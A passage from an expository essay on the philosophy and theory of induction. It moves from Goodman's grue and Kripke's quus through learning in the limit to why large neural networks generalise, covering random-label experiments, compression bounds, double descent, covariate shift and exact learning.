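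### Green and grue

Goodman's puzzle arises even if we grant that we may expect the future to resemble the past. Call an object grue if it is green before the start of 2100 and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. If we project "green", we expect emeralds in 2101 to be green, and if we project "grue", we expect them to be blue. Both predictions continue a pattern that has held without exception.

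Goodman argued that we cannot reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since whether "grue" or "green" needs a date depends on the language we start with. An object is "bleen" if it is blue before 2100 and green afterwards. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before 2100 and bleen afterwards, and would think "green" was the artificial word. Goodman proposed that we may project predicates that are entrenched, meaning that people have often used them in past predictions. This describes fairly well how people make predictions, but it is less clear that it gives a speaker of the other language any reason to change.

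Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that Goodman's difficulty is separate from Hume's. Even if we knew that induction is justified, we would not know which of the many patterns in our observations to extend. The no-free-lunch theorems avoid this difficulty by treating every pattern alike.

The VC dimension does not single out a rule either. We can turn any hypothesis class for yes/no questions into a new one by reversing every function's answers on some fixed set of cases, such as all those that arise after 2100. The new class shatters exactly the same sets, because reversing certain answers only reorders the full list of possible labellings. It therefore has the same VC dimension and an equally strong guarantee. If the sample contains no cases from after 2100, the two classes also fit it equally well. The guarantees don't tell a developer which class to use for the later cases, since those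 come from outside the distribution that produced the sample.

If a network is trained on sums of numbers with up to 16 digits, its examples fit addition perfectly. A function that adds numbers of up to 16 digits and returns 5 for anything longer fits them equally well. Both functions have zero risk on the training distribution, so a preference for addition has to come from the developer's design or another source of inductive bias.

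### Plus and quus

Kripke used a function much like that one for a different purpose. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), he presented an argument that he had found, as he cautiously put it, in the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Imagine a woman who has never added a number as large as 57. The choice of 57 is unimportant, because everybody's past sums have some upper limit. Somebody now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant quus:

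$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

All her past answers fit this function as well as they fit addition.

The sceptic accepts that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125 but questions whether the speaker uses the word "plus" to stand for addition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two ways in which the speaker's answer can be correct. It is correct in arithmetic because 125 is the sum, but it is correct as an answer to her question only if "plus", as she uses it, stands for addition.

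She cannot reply that she remembers what she meant. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, the sceptic already allows her a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about her mind and behaviour. If she still can't find a fact that makes it true that she meant plus, no such fact exists. The argument starts with her past use because she and the sceptic need words with settled meanings in order to talk. But if nothing settled what she meant yesterday, the same is true of what she means today, and neither 125 nor 5 is right or wrong. Kripke called that conclusion "insane and intolerable", so the puzzle is to find the mistake in the argument.

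A satisfactory answer must identify a fact that picks out addition from all its rivals, including those that diverge from it only for enormous numbers. According to Kripke, the answer must also show why she should say 125, given what she meant, and not merely explain why she will say it. Philosophers disagree about how to understand this second requirement, and some deny that meaning is normative in the sense Kripke seems to intend.

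Kripke's problem differs most clearly from Goodman's where both use the word "grue". *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'* (1993) quotes Kripke's own comparison. Goodman asks why we expect grass to stay green, when until now it has been grue just as reliably. Kripke asks whether the woman's word "green" meant grue all along. If it did, once the date has passed she ought to apply the word to the sky and no longer to grass.

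Further observation would settle the first kind of question, at least for the cases observed. Once the keeper has dealt with an ambulance, the learner knows what she does with ambulances, and people in 2101 can check the colour of an emerald. More observations would not answer Kripke's sceptic, who has already granted them all. If the woman says 5 tomorrow, this won't show that she meant quus, because she may have meant plus and made a mistake. Calling it a mistake requires a standard that does not simply copy whatever she says, and the sceptic asks where that standard comes from.

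### Dispositions

Her dispositions to answer do not single out addition either. On the simplest version of the view that they do, to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to answer with the sum, as a fragile glass is disposed to break. These dispositions cover many questions that nobody has asked her, including 68 + 57, but they too are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can redefine the strange function so that it gives 5 only for those numbers, and her dispositions will then fit it as well as they fit addition.

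The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions have no such limit. A glass on Earth would break if struck near Alpha Centauri, although it could never get there intact. Similarly, we can talk about what the woman would answer if she could continue in the same way with longer numbers. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass would be the same kind of object near Alpha Centauri as it is here, whereas a woman who could handle the longest numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't show that she has the potential to be world champion now. Kripke worried that we have no idea what anyone with such a brain would say. She might go mad, or answer as if "plus" meant quus.

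People also make systematic errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 for 19 + 19. We want to say that he means addition and gets it wrong, but if his dispositions determine his meaning, he means a function for which 28 is the right answer. Jared Warren has replied that only stable dispositions in normal conditions count, when the speaker is sober, rested and clear-headed. But someone who meant quus could be clear-headed and still give the sum by mistake. To exclude this case, the description of normal conditions would apparently have to include that the speaker means addition, which is what the account was supposed to explain.

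Kripke also argued that the matter cannot be settled by appealing to a machine whose mechanism is supposed to embody addition. A real machine can handle only so many digits before it runs out of parts or wears out, and it can malfunction. Whether an output counts as a malfunction depends on what the designer intended the machine to do, so the sceptic can ask the same question about the designer's intentions as about the woman's.

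I think the difficulty about error is more serious than the one about finite brains. A theory of meaning might be acceptable even if it is a little vague about numbers that nobody could write down, but it must distinguish between meaning something else and making a mistake.

### Simplicity, shared practice and basic facts

Another reply is that addition is simpler than quus, so it is the better hypothesis about what the woman meant. Kripke answered that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses only if there is a fact for them to describe, and the sceptic denies that there is one. The reply also makes her knowledge of her own meaning look odd, because she doesn't seem to work out what she means by surveying her past sums and choosing the simplest explanation.

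David Lewis gave simplicity a more ambitious role, as part of what determines a word's meaning. He thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits its use. Quus is "worse by a disjunction", since it follows one rule for small numbers and another for large ones. If he is right, the same principle favours green over grue. Boghossian doubts that a notion of naturalness suited to physical properties will extend to mathematical functions. If meaning depends on the structure of the world in this way, it is also hard to see why a speaker should have any special authority about what she means. Lewis's proposal is at least an attempt to explain what makes the answer correct, unlike an ordinary appeal to simplicity.

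Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, concedes that there is no fact of the kind the sceptic wants, but denies that we need one. We say that somebody means plus by "plus" when her answers agree with ours often enough, and we withdraw the description if her answers become bizarre. This practice is useful. For example, when a customer asks a grocer for five apples, the transaction works because they both count in the same way. A person considered on her own would have nothing to compare her answers with, so whatever seemed right to her would be right.

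Blackburn objects that a community is in no better position than an isolated individual. The answers its members have given or would ever give are finite in number, so they also fit a function that diverges later. Whatever seems right to the community would also be right, as it was for the individual. Wright (1984) agrees that the community fares no better if correctness must be fully objective, but he thinks a thinner notion of correctness is still available. Another objection is that Kripke's account relies on rules about when we may say that somebody means plus. If no fact determines what any rule requires, then no fact determines what those rules require either.

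A final reply is that meaning plus is a basic fact that we shouldn't expect to explain in other terms. Kripke admitted that this reply may be irrefutable but thought it desperate, because it leaves us with a state of a finite mind that somehow settles the answers to infinitely many questions and of which the speaker is directly aware. Colin McGinn replied that the sceptic had assumed that facts about meaning must reduce to facts of another kind. We don't usually reject a fact just because we can't reduce it. Boghossian has some sympathy with the view but questions how such a fact could guide anyone. If applying a rule takes an inference from the rule to the case, and inference itself consists in following rules, then every application requires another one before it. Others draw on Wittgenstein's remarks about interpretation to deny that applying a rule always takes a separate inference.

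None of these replies is generally accepted. The basic-fact view probably has the least trouble distinguishing meaning from error, because it doesn't derive a standard of correctness from behaviour. But it gives us very little to look for in a brain or a computer.

### Is a trained network in this position?

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to large language models. They regard these models as a working version of the idea that an expression's meaning lies in its use, because a model learns from patterns in how people use words and gets no separate statement of what the words mean. The training data correspond to the woman's past sums. A finite history of use does not justify one way of extending a pattern over another, so correct answers on a finite test, even one with out-of-distribution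 cases, do not establish that the model has acquired the rule.

They anticipate the reply that a trained network has dispositions because it assigns probabilities to words in contexts that were not in its training data. They answer that we have no reason to assume these probabilities extend in the right way beyond the domain that produced them. This is a fair point about induction, but Kripke's objection to dispositions is different, because it would remain even if we knew every output the network would ever give.

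Barman and colleagues also consider inductive biases. Developers can add a bias that leads a model to the correct rule, and earlier work has shown that idealised transformers can carry out any computable procedure. Barman and colleagues reply that being able to program a network to run a procedure does not show that it can learn new rules. This is true, but it again concerns what networks will do.

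Suppose two networks have trained on sums of numbers below 57 and fit them all. Because their designs differ, one outputs 125 for 68 + 57 and the other outputs 5. An engineer who understood their inductive biases could have predicted both outputs, but her explanations would have the same form, and nothing in them would show that 5 is wrong. To show that, she has to mention that she wanted the network to compute addition. An inductive bias can therefore address the problem raised by the no-free-lunch theorem, by making some predictions more likely than others and, with luck, favouring the right ones, but it doesn't address Kripke's problem because it doesn't explain what makes addition the target.

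Engineers can usually ignore the question Kripke's sceptic raises, because a wrong 30-digit sum is wrong on any theory of meaning that lets us do arithmetic. If the sceptic were right, no fact would determine what the engineer means by "addition", just as no fact would determine which rule the network's output follows. Kripke's argument therefore gives no reason to think that the problem is worse for networks than for people.

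Barman and colleagues do see one difference between a human speaker and a model. A community goes on correcting a speaker, whereas a model under test is only scored against a benchmark, which they call a frozen record of judgements about fixed cases. This is true during a test, but developers retrain models after people complain about their answers. A community can also apply its standards to things that take no part in its practices, as when a broken calculator gives wrong answers that nobody corrects. The lack of continuing correction may matter to whether a network is guided by a rule, but its answers can agree or conflict with the rule either way.

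They also present Kripke's argument as a reason not to expect rule-following from finite use, and connect it with experiments in which their models' accuracy collapsed on longer sums. The argument does not predict that collapse. The woman in Kripke's example correctly answers 125, and the sceptic could question a network that added numbers of every length correctly in the same way. The collapse is evidence about the inductive biases of those networks. Their practical advice, that finite tests need care, has a simpler justification, since any finite set of right answers also fits functions that give wrong answers to later cases.

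Barman and colleagues propose that models need two capacities in addition to experience of use. One is abstraction, which replaces particular values with variables, and the other is recursion, which lets a finite procedure extend to cases of any size. Both might well improve a network's answers, but they answer the sceptic no better than a reply Kripke had already considered, that the woman learned to add by putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them. The sceptic says that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which differs from counting when the heaps are large. A recursive definition of addition relies on the idea of the next number, which the sceptic can reinterpret in the same way. Barman and colleagues call their justification for the two principles pragmatic, and the objection does little to weaken that more modest justification.

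### Learning in the limit

Letting the sample grow forever might avoid the problem. A learner succeeds in the limit if it may change its hypothesis as examples arrive but eventually settles on the right one and keeps it. E. Mark Gold's theorem concerns which classes of hypotheses allow this. For example, a learner can succeed in the limit at judging whether every number in an endless sequence is positive. It starts by accepting the claim and rejects it if a counterexample appears. It needs to change its hypothesis at most once, but if the claim is true, it can never be certain that no counterexample will appear.

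The method also works for functions like quus. Suppose the labels come either from addition or from a function that adds numbers below some unknown threshold and gives 5 otherwise. The learner guesses addition until a label contradicts it, and then guesses the highest threshold that fits all the labels so far. If every sum eventually appears, the learner will settle on the right function after finitely many revisions. But as long as it is still guessing addition, the examples alone cannot rule out that a later label will contradict that guess.

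Barman and colleagues argue that this does not answer Kripke, because learning in the limit assumes that terms keep a constant meaning as the sample grows, which the sceptic disputes. I think they are right. Success is defined by comparing the learner's final hypothesis with a function that is already fixed, and each new label counts as evidence only if it is correct for that function. Unlimited labels can show which function fits them, but the sceptic asks what would make any of them mistaken.

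The formal part of their argument is weaker. According to one proposition in their appendix, a set is computable in the limit only if one program can list its members and another can list everything outside it. Those are the conditions for ordinary computability, and they conflict with the appendix's own definition of computability in the limit. The set of computer programs that eventually halt is a counterexample. It is computable in the limit because a learner can guess that a program never halts and change its guess if the program does halt. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide which programs halt. The objection about constant meaning doesn't depend on this proposition.

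According to a second proposition, certain universal and existential claims are not learnable with one change of mind if the learner gives roughly equal probabilities to any two out-of-distribution items. This condition resembles Wolpert's equal weighting of every possible situation, and a similar reply applies. A learner that favours no particular way of continuing beyond its data can't be expected to generalise there. Real networks usually favour some continuations heavily, even when those are the wrong ones.

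## Why large neural networks generalise when the classical bounds say little

Classical learning theory assumes a hypothesis class of limited richness, and large neural networks do not meet this condition. They can fit almost any set of answers, including nonsense, yet they often do well on new cases. Training must therefore favour some of the functions that fit the sample over others. Researchers disagree about whether explaining this requires a new theory.

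### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated the problem using CIFAR10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. They trained an image network called Inception, with about 1.6 million parameters, on the 50,000 training images. It classified all of these correctly, along with 85.75% of the test images. The researchers then gave each training image a random label and trained the network again with the same settings. It still matched every training label, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing would achieve.

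Other designs gave similar results. A plain network with one hidden layer fitted 99.34% of the random labels. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels, even though its settings had not been adjusted for the task.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2m + d$ parameters can produce any set of answers for $m$ different cases, each described by $d$ numbers. A CIFAR10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so about 103,000 parameters are enough for the 50,000 training images. A class that contains all such networks shatters the training sample, so its VC dimension is at least 50,000.

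The experiment shows that the classical bounds are useless for these networks. A uniform convergence bound must hold for every distribution, including one that attaches random labels to images. On that distribution, the gap between Inception's training and test accuracy was about 90 percentage points. Any such bound for the same class of networks and sample size must therefore also allow a gap of about 90 points with the genuine labels, where the actual gap was only 14.

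The same training procedure also reached functions that had memorised random labels, so counting only the functions that training can reach still leaves a very rich class. Regularisation, which means discouraging complicated functions during training, for example by penalising large weights, was useful but did not account for most of the success. Adding such a penalty and randomly cropping the training images raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%.

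### When uniform convergence fails

A theorist could shrink the class further, to the functions that training returns when the labels are genuine. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, proved that even this can fail. In their simplest example, each case has a label of +1 or −1, a few features that reveal the label, and very many that are pure noise. The learner predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the features. The weights start at zero, and a single training step adds each example's features, multiplied by its label, to the weights. The weights on the noise features therefore end up as a sum of the noise in the sample.

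With their settings, the informative features contribute 4 to the total in the right direction. On a new case, the noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in the case. With 1,000 noise features per training example, the noise features typically contribute about 1 in either direction, and they outweigh the informative features in fewer than one case in 20,000. But on a training example, the weights contain that example's own noise, which contributes about 32 in the right direction.

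Reversing the sign of every noise feature in the training sample, while keeping the labels, gives a mirror sample. The informative features still contribute 4 in the right direction, but the noise now contributes about 32 in the wrong direction. The learned function therefore gets every example in the mirror sample wrong, even though its risk is close to zero. Because the noise is symmetric around zero, the mirror sample was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original.

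Uniform convergence has to hold on every sample outside one small excluded group. We cannot exclude all the mirror samples as unrepresentative, because every sample is the mirror of another. Excluding one from each pair would remove about half of the possible samples, and the theorem allows at most a quarter. The best possible bound on the gap is therefore close to 100 percentage points, although the learner hardly ever makes a mistake on new cases.

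Nagarajan and Kolter found a similar effect in an ordinary neural network trained to distinguish points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network got all of these points wrong, although its error on random new points was low and fell as the sample grew. They also checked several published bounds on networks trained to read handwritten digits. In one setting, quadrupling the sample made the bounds at least 2.5 times larger, while the test error roughly halved.

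These settings were carefully chosen, and the bounds improved when training used larger batches of examples. Nagarajan and Kolter only conjecture that deep networks in general combine a simple overall pattern with small irregularities of this kind. They also leave open whether uniform convergence could work for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

### A thousand thermometers

A simple linear model can also fit its sample perfectly and still predict well. Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses an example in which each feature is the right answer plus random noise. For instance, suppose a gardener wants to estimate how far today's temperature differs from the seasonal average, using readings from $d$ thermometers. The true difference and the error of each thermometer all have a standard deviation of one degree. The gardener has readings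 from 20 past days on which somebody also recorded the true temperature, and estimates the temperature with a weighted sum of the readings.

With fewer than 20 thermometers, the usual method, least squares, picks the weights with the lowest squared error on the 20 days. If the quantities are normally distributed, the expected squared error on a new day is

$$\frac{19}{(d+1)(19-d)} \quad \text{for } d \le 18.$$

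The factor $d+1$ reflects the extra information from more thermometers, and $19-d$ reflects the difficulty of setting more weights from the same 20 days. The last three figures in the table, for larger numbers of thermometers, are approximate.

| Thermometers | Expected squared error on a new day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.19 |
| 15 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 1.00 |
| 20 | infinite |
| 40 | 0.05 |
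| 100 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 |

With 20 thermometers, exactly one set of weights reproduces all 20 temperatures. It often includes huge positive and negative weights, which magnify the thermometers' errors on other days. With more than 20, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly, so the result depends on which one the method chooses. Gradient descent that starts from zero weights chooses the set with the smallest sum of squares,

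$$w = X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}y,$$

where $X$ is the table of readings, with one row per day, and $y$ is the list of true temperatures. This happens because each step adds some multiple of the 20 rows to the weights, and only one perfect fit can be built up from those rows. Small weights favour something close to an average of all the thermometers, in which their errors largely cancel out.

In this pattern, called double descent, the error falls, rises as the class becomes just large enough to fit the sample perfectly, and then falls again. Part of the second fall in this example comes from the information in the extra readings, since no method could get the error below $1/(d+1)$. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to double descent in 2019 with neural networks, decision trees and other methods, but Wilson traces it to at least 1989. Alicia Curth and colleagues object that, for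 several of the simpler methods, the ordinary U-shaped curve returns if we count only the parameters effectively in use.

Benign overfitting means fitting the noise in a sample perfectly without much harm to predictions. Suppose the records of the true temperature are wrong by about half a degree, a squared error of 0.25. With 1,000 thermometers, the fitted weights reproduce all 20 wrong records exactly, yet the expected squared error in estimating the true temperature is only about 0.02. The weights average the thermometers, with a tiny correction to each weight. These corrections depend on the thermometers' accidental errors on those 20 days, so together they shift the estimate by about half a degree on each of those days but by only about 0.07 of a degree on a new day.

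Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, report a similar analysis by Peter Bartlett and colleagues, who split the learned function into a simple part that predicts and a "spiky" part that fits the noise. Sterkenburg and colleagues also explain why no bound on the gap between sample error and risk can shrink to zero when the function fits the noise. If a random 10% of yes/no labels are wrong and a network fits them all, its sample error is zero but its risk on equally noisy new cases is at least 10%, so the gap is at least 10 points however large the sample is. They call the resulting bounds vacuous, which seems too strong when the noise is low, since a proof that the gap is at most 12 points would still be informative.

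### Short descriptions instead of small classes

Another kind of bound allows a very rich class but treats its functions unequally. Before seeing the sample, the theorist gives each function $h$ a weight $P(h)$, so that the weights add up to no more than 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class then satisfies

$$L_D(h) \le L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

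As before, $L_D(h)$ is the risk and $L_S(h)$ is the error on a sample of $m$ examples. The new term, $\ln(1/P(h))$, penalises choosing a function that had a low weight $P(h)$ beforehand.

The proof gives each function a share, $\delta P(h)$, of the permitted failure probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a single function's risk exceeds its sample error by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2mt^2}$. Setting this upper limit equal to $\delta P(h)$ and solving for $t$ gives the square root in the formula. The shares add up to no more than $\delta$, so the bound holds for all the functions at once. Structural risk minimisation spreads its failure probability over classes in a similar way. If every function in a finite class has the same weight, $\ln(1/P(h))$ equals $\ln|H|$, so the bound again depends on the size of the class.

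A compression bound gives each hypothesis $h$ a weight $P(h)$ based on the length of its description. If a code fixed in advance describes $h$ in $C(h)$ bits, and no description is the beginning of another, we can set $P(h) = 2^{-C(h)}$. The term $\ln(1/P(h))$ in the bound is then $C(h)\ln 2$. For an ordinary compressed file, Wilson adds $2\ln C(h)$ to this term to account for indicating where the file ends.

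For the park keeper's ten features, suppose the first bit indicates whether a conjunction or a full table of answers follows. A conjunction then takes 17 bits and a table 1,025, so the penalties are almost the same as under structural risk minimisation. The class contains every possible function, but a learner that finds a conjunction with few errors gets nearly as good a guarantee as if it had considered only conjunctions.

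This kind of bound also distinguishes genuine labels from random ones. A list of 50,000 random labels from ten categories takes about 166,000 bits to record, so a network that reproduces them all must almost certainly take about that many bits to describe. The penalty is then at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{166{,}000 \times 0.693}{2 \times 50{,}000}} \approx 1.07,$$

which guarantees nothing, as it should. A network trained on genuine labels may have a much shorter description if the labels follow a pattern. Wilson reports a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR10 error of a network with millions of parameters, which holds with at least 95% probability.

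PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to a learner that picks a function at random from a distribution $Q$. The penalty in the bound becomes the divergence of $Q$ from $P$, which can be much smaller than the penalty for specifying one function exactly. For instance, if a network works equally well when we change its weights slightly, the penalty need not include their last few decimal places. Researchers often call compression bounds PAC-Bayes bounds too.

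The choice of $P$ matters a lot. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) studies bounds for choosing the text of a prompt and points out that an uninformative $P$ can make them vacuous when there are few examples. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), giving all 20-token prompts equal weight makes $\ln(1/P)$ about 216. With 100 examples, the penalty is then above 1. A $P$ that favours sensible prompts could make the penalty smaller.

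### Bounds for language models

The first useful bound of this kind for a neural network came in 2017, for a small network that read handwritten digits. Bounds now exist for large language models, but many of them apply only to a modified version of the model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) cites a 2024 bound for Meta's language model LLaMA2, which applies to a version that stores each weight in only 2 bits. The original model could have a different risk. Similarly, in Nagarajan and Kolter's example, deleting the noise weights gives a function with a good bound, but that bound does not apply to the function the learner returned.

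Some of the bounds are also very weak. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the average loss of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, at 14.84 bits per token. Guessing evenly among all of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 15.62 bits, and guessing among about 29,000 would give 14.84. The measured loss was 7.37 bits, equivalent to guessing among about 165 tokens. For Google's larger Gemma-2B, the bound was 13.60 bits, the guessing level 17.97 and the measured loss 6.43. These bounds used a calibration sample of 200,000. With a sample of 32,000, the bound for GPT-2 Small rose to 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing.

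Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained much tighter bounds for Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters. They studied further training in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. Because the original model is fixed before this training starts, only the change to its weights needs to be described. They first trained a strong version in the usual way, then trained a second version to imitate it by adjusting very few numbers, each limited to five values. The second version kept 84–97% of the first one's accuracy, and its weight changes were on average about 14,800 times more compressible.

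A language model also chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers as a separate input drawn independently of the model, so the choice of words becomes an ordinary function. Their lower bounds on accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries hold with 95% confidence. These bounds are 9–51% above the original model's accuracy and within 6–11% of the second version's. They had 456,285 mathematics questions, and by their formula, a penalty of 7.5 percentage points with that many questions corresponds to a change of roughly a kilobyte.

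A random test set is an easier way to measure a model's accuracy than a compression bound, and it requires no compression. The bound is mainly useful because it may help explain why training worked. It also requires new cases to come from the training distribution, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Is a new theory needed?

Sterkenburg reports that Belkin has called for a "new framework for a 'theory of induction'". Belkin's guiding principle is to choose the smoothest function that fits the data perfectly. The thermometer weights are an example if smoothness means a small sum of squares. For deep networks, the challenge is to find the right notion of smoothness and to show that training favours functions that are smooth in that sense.

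Wilson replies that PAC-Bayes and compression bounds have explained the main phenomena for decades. In his view, a learner should have a very flexible class and a soft preference for simple functions that fit. One of his examples is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of $x$:

$$\text{loss} = \text{error on the sample} + \sum_{j} \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1.$$

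Here $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$. If the data lie close to a line, the penalty leads to a fit close to a line, but the polynomial can also use its higher powers to fit pure noise. Wilson cites evidence that large networks have a similar preference for simple functions, and that this preference is stronger in larger language models. He suggests that as a network grows, simple functions correspond to a greater share of its possible parameter settings. In support, he cites an experiment in which researchers drew parameters at random until the training loss was low, and found that the resulting networks generalised about as well as normally trained ones.

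Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that both explanations are incomplete. A low VC dimension guarantees that sample error is close to risk, without assuming that the world is simple. A preference for simple individual functions helps only if simple functions fit the data and continue to fit new cases. What counts as simple also depends on the code used to describe functions, and for any function, however strange, some code gives it a short description. There is evidence that the preference does not suit every problem. Damien Teney and colleagues found that a common type of network has a nearly ideal bias for classifying images but a poor one for tabular data.

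A compression bound remains valid despite this objection. If a network fits a large sample and its description is short in a code fixed beforehand, its risk is probably low, whether or not the world is simple. But the theorem doesn't explain why such a network exists for photographs or English text, or why training finds it. Wilson answers that natural data also favour short descriptions, but this claim about the world needs its own evidence.

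Noisy labels are a harder test for his position. A network that has memorised yes/no labels, a random 10% of which are wrong, has to store the pattern of errors, which takes about 0.47 bits per example. The penalty in the compression formula then cannot fall much below 0.40, however large the sample. But if the network overfits benignly, its risk may be not much above 10%. The formula therefore cannot give a tight bound for a network that has fitted noise perfectly, although it works well for one that could have fitted noise but learned from clean labels.

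Bounds that apply to networks exactly as trained would help settle the dispute. Nagarajan and Kolter ask for bounds that are small, improve with more data at the same rate as the real error, change with network size as the real error does, and get worse when more labels are random. In 2019 they knew of none that met all these conditions. If compression bounds met them for many kinds of network and data, Wilson's case would be much stronger. It would be weaker if researchers found networks that fit their samples and compress equally well but differ greatly in test error, because something other than compressibility would have to explain the difference. Changing the training method while holding the network and data fixed would show how much the method contributes to generalisation.

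At present, Wilson seems right that benign overfitting and double descent are not unique to neural networks, and that a rich class of functions can still have a useful generalisation guarantee. His claim that generalisation never needed rethinking goes too far, because the existing bounds do not explain why training finds functions that suit the data.

### A low risk leaves many functions possible

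Even a tight bound limits only the average error on cases like those in the sample. Suppose the 1,024 kinds of arrival at the park are equally common and a bound guarantees a risk of at most 5%. A function can get up to 51 kinds wrong and still meet this guarantee, and more than $10^{86}$ functions meet it. The keeper's rule is only one of them, and we can't tell from the bound whether the learner has found it.

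## Low average error and getting a rule exactly right

A spam filter that misjudges one email in a million is practically perfect, but for addition people usually want more than a low error rate. Someone who adds correctly except when a carry runs across nine columns has not quite learned to add, even though such sums almost never come up.

### An adder that forgets long carries

A function that adds two 20-digit numbers might check only the eight columns to the right of each column to work out whether a carry arrives. This is enough unless the digits in each of those eight columns sum to 9, in which case the function adds no carry. It therefore gives a wrong answer whenever a column creates a carry and the digits in each of the next eight columns to the left sum to 9.

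The fatal carry can start in any of the twelve lowest columns, so with the same probabilities for random digits as before (0.45 for creating a carry and 0.1 for passing one on), the risk is about

$$12 \times 0.45 \times 0.1^8 = 5.4 \times 10^{-8},$$

or one in 18.5 million. A random sample of a million sums has about a 95% chance of containing none that expose the fault, and the function's sample error is then zero. Yet there are $10^{40}$ pairs of 20-digit numbers (counting those with leading zeros), so the function gets more than $10^{32}$ sums wrong. Looking at one more column would make the errors about ten times rarer. A developer could repeat that improvement many times and report a lower error each time, but a function with any fixed limit still fails on long enough numbers.

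Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, generated sums so that long carries are common. Their program picks a carry chain length from zero to the number of digits, each with equal probability, and then picks a random sum with a chain of that length. In a 20-digit sum, a chain of 20 runs from the units column to the leftmost column. The forgetful adder fails on chains of 9 or more, which make up 12 of the 21 possible lengths, so its risk on these sums is about 57%. The function and the rules of addition are the same as before, and only the mix of cases has changed.

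### When the mix of cases changes

Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of cases changes while the correct answers stay fixed. Shai Ben-David, who co-wrote *Understanding Machine Learning*, developed a bound with several colleagues on how much harm a change of distribution can do. If $D$ is the old distribution and $D'$ the new one, every function $h$ in a class $H$ satisfies

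$$L_{D'}(h) \le L_D(h) + d_H(D, D') + \lambda.$$

The divergence $d_H$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of functions in $H$, between how often the two functions disagree under $D$ and how often they disagree under $D'$. The last term, $\lambda$, the best joint error, is the lowest total of old risk and new risk that any single function in $H$ achieves.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the function with the lowest joint error. If $h$ gets a new case wrong, then either $h^*$ also gets it wrong or the two functions disagree, so the new risk of $h$ is at most the new risk of $h^*$ plus their rate of disagreement on new cases. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on old cases plus $d_H$. When they disagree on an old case, at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on old cases is at most the sum of their old risks. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

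The bound works well for modest changes. Suppose ambulances rise from 2% of arrivals at the park to 10%, and all other arrivals shrink in proportion. No group of arrivals changes its share by more than 8 percentage points, so the divergence is at most 0.08. If some function in the class matches all the keeper's decisions, $\lambda$ is zero, and a function with a risk of 5% before the change has a risk of at most 13% after it. A function that got every ambulance wrong, plus other arrivals that made up 3% of the old total, would go from 5% to 12.8%.

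For the two ways of generating sums, the bound is almost useless. If the class contains both correct addition and the forgetful adder, these two functions disagree on one random sum in 18.5 million but on 57% of the sums with long carries. The divergence is therefore at least 0.57, so the bound can't guarantee an error below 57% for any function in the class, even correct addition. The bound is even weaker for longer numbers. Addition and the earlier function that returns 5 for anything above 16 digits never disagree on the training distribution but almost always disagree on 30-digit sums. If the class contains both, the bound guarantees only that the error is no more than about 100%.

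The bound also fails if no function has low error on both distributions, for instance because a new keeper is stricter about bicycles. A developer can estimate the divergence from unlabelled new cases, but estimating $\lambda$ requires the correct answers to those cases.

### Exact learning

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, propose a different goal. Exact learning, an idea they take from a 1988 paper by the computer scientist Dana Angluin, requires a function to be right in every case. They replace the average loss with the worst one:

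$$L^*(h) = \sup_{x} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\text{loss of } h(x) \mid x\,\right].$$

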